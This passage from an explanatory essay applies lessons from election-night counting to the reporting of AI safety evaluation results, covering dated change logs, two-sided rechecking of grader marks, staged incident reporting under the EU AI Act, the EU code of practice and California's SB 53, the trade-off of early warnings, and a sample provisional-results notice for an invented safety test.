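Without a record of changes, readers cannot tell a routine correction from a suspicious one. In November 2020, the national data feed mistakenly added almost 77,000 votes to West Virginia's presidential count, bringing it to 108 percent of the final total. The feed's operators removed them the next day. Curiel and colleagues found few such errors, but other people copying the results also noticed changes, and some built conspiracy theories around them. A dated note beside each change would have immediately shown readers the innocent reason for it.

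A change log for the invented safety test might look like this.

| Date | Version | Graded | Safe | Type of change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 1 | 80 | 76 | First figure | |
| 22 March | 2 | 100 | 88 | Completion | Graders finished 20 long conversations, of which 12 were safe |
| 5 April | 3 | 100 | 89 | Correction | A recheck changed two marks to safe and one to unsafe |

The score has fallen from an early 95 percent to 89, and the model has failed. The old figures are still there, so a reader who saw the first one can find out why it changed. By contrast, readers could compare OpenAI's first figures for GPT-6 Astra only because someone had archived the page.

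Comparisons should use figures from the same stage of reporting. If next year's model has only a first figure, a report should compare it with this year's first figure of 95 percent, not the final 89. When a benchmark changes, its publisher should score old and new models on the same version. This can be expensive, or impossible if a developer has withdrawn an old model and the evaluators didn't keep its answers.

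### Rechecking both kinds of mark

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can only raise a score, so a recheck should also cover at least a random sample of those marked right. With 76 cases marked safe and 4 marked unsafe, a reviewer could check all 4 and a random 20 of the 76. If one of those 20 turned out to be unsafe, the best estimate would be that about four of the 76 were marked incorrectly.

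However, a small sample gives limited reassurance. If nine of the 76 marks were wrong, a random sample of 20 would miss all nine about 5% of the time.

Reviewers may also be influenced by the first mark or by knowing whose model they are grading. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary European Union code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, suggests limiting this kind of bias by hiding such information from graders and reporting how often graders agree.

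### Staged incident reports in law

Laws on AI incidents already separate a quick first report from a fuller later one. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of high-risk AI systems, and California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers of the most advanced models.

| Rules | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Within 2 days for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | A complete report if the first was incomplete |
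| EU code of practice | Within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | At least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |
| SB 53 | Within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | An amended report if the developer chooses |

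The time limits in Article 73 are maximums. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must normally report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident. It must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. National authorities have seven days from the first report to take appropriate measures, so they may have to act before the investigation is complete.

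Under the code of practice, the first report on an incident covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the model's involvement, and the developer must record anything it doesn't yet know. The analysis of root causes can come later. Developers may include several similar incidents in the report on the first one, so there can be fewer reports than incidents.

The EU delayed parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but not Article 73. The amended timetable on Holistic AI's *Article 113* page shows that the act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. The rules that classify systems as high-risk start later, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 therefore probably has little practical effect until those dates. The rules for general-purpose models have applied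 since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed since the previous summary. Incidents that take a long time to review will therefore appear in a later year's summary, where readers could mistake them for a rise in harm.

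Deadlines alone will not make these records comparable. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that it is hard to judge consistently which incidents are serious enough to report. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends standard categories and an independent agency to investigate the causes of major incidents, as transport safety boards do.

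### When to wait and when to warn

Waiting for complete results avoids misleading early counts, but it withholds information people could act on. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning first among the purposes of incident reporting, because authorities need to spot harmful patterns while they can still intervene.

How much evidence a warning needs depends on the cost of being wrong. Let H be the harm that a correct warning would prevent, C the cost of a false alarm and p the probability that the danger is real. Warning early is worthwhile if

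p > C/(C + H)

If a false alarm is a tenth as bad as the harm it warns of, a probability of harm just over 9 percent is enough to justify a warning. Four unsafe results among the first 80 could therefore justify telling a regulator about those four cases, even though the other 76 are not enough to announce a pass.

Waiting makes the most sense when nobody needs the figure yet. A customer choosing between two models can usually wait a few weeks for a reliable ranking, and a premature one may be hard to correct once people have seen it. A developer that wants to publish a score at launch can still give the bounds on the final score.

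If publishers announce bad news early and good news late, their first reports will look worse than the final record. They should state this policy so that readers can allow for the difference.

Withholding early results can also create suspicion, as it did in Bolivia. Early figures can expose fraud. Curiel and colleagues note that parallel counts, in which independent observers compile their own results, helped catch attempted fraud by authorities in the Philippines in 1986 and Panama in 1989. They caution that American election-night totals cannot do this, because they come from the official count and do not arrive in random order.

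### Explaining a shift in advance

There is some evidence that surprise damages trust. *Suspicious Minds*, a study of American presidential elections, used surveys from before and after the 2020 vote. People who had not expected their candidate to lose lowered their rating of the election's integrity by about 0.52 points more than people who had expected to lose. Most of the surprised group were Republicans, who had also heard Trump's claims of fraud, but ratings also fell, by smaller amounts, among independents and Biden supporters who had not expected Biden to win.

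Explaining a likely shift beforehand might make people less surprised when an early lead disappears, although the survey measured surprise at the outcome, not at the movement of the count. Election officials and news organisations tried to explain the shift before the 2020 election. Many people still took the late votes as evidence of fraud, but we cannot know how many more would have done so without the warnings.

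Indirect support comes from experiments on prebunking, which means warning people that someone may try to mislead them and explaining how. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) in which such warnings modestly improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that few studies have tested prebunking outside experiments. Some prebunking warnings also slightly reduce trust in ambiguous but true news. A notice that early figures are unreliable could similarly make readers doubt sound figures.

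A good notice therefore explains why the results may change. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission explains that states have different rules for counting mail, provisional and overseas ballots, and that officials then look for discrepancies. It does not predict which candidate will gain. Naming the likely direction is more useful when late results have consistently moved one way, but the expected early lead may not appear, as in California's most closely watched House races in 2026.

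### A checklist and a model notice

1. Decide when to publish, and which units to process first, before seeing any results.
2. Start the slowest units early, or finish a random sample before publishing.
3. State how many units are outstanding, of what kind, and when the next update is due.
4. Give the lowest and highest possible result, and say whether any threshold is passed, failed or undecided.
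5. Explain why the late units may differ, and in which direction if past results show one.
6. Date and number each version, keep the old figures, and label each change as completion, correction or re-measurement.
7. Recheck marks of both kinds.
8. Report serious harm promptly, with the unknowns marked.

For the invented safety test, the first notice could read:

> **Provisional result, version 1, 1 March.** We have graded 80 of 100 cases. The model behaved safely in 76 and unsafely in 4. The other 20 are long conversations that people are still grading. Our earlier models did worse on long conversations than on short ones. If none of the current grades change, the final score will be between 76 and 96 percent. We require 90 percent for release, so the model has not yet passed or failed. We will publish the full result on 22 March, whatever it is, and list any later changes with their dates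 and reasons.
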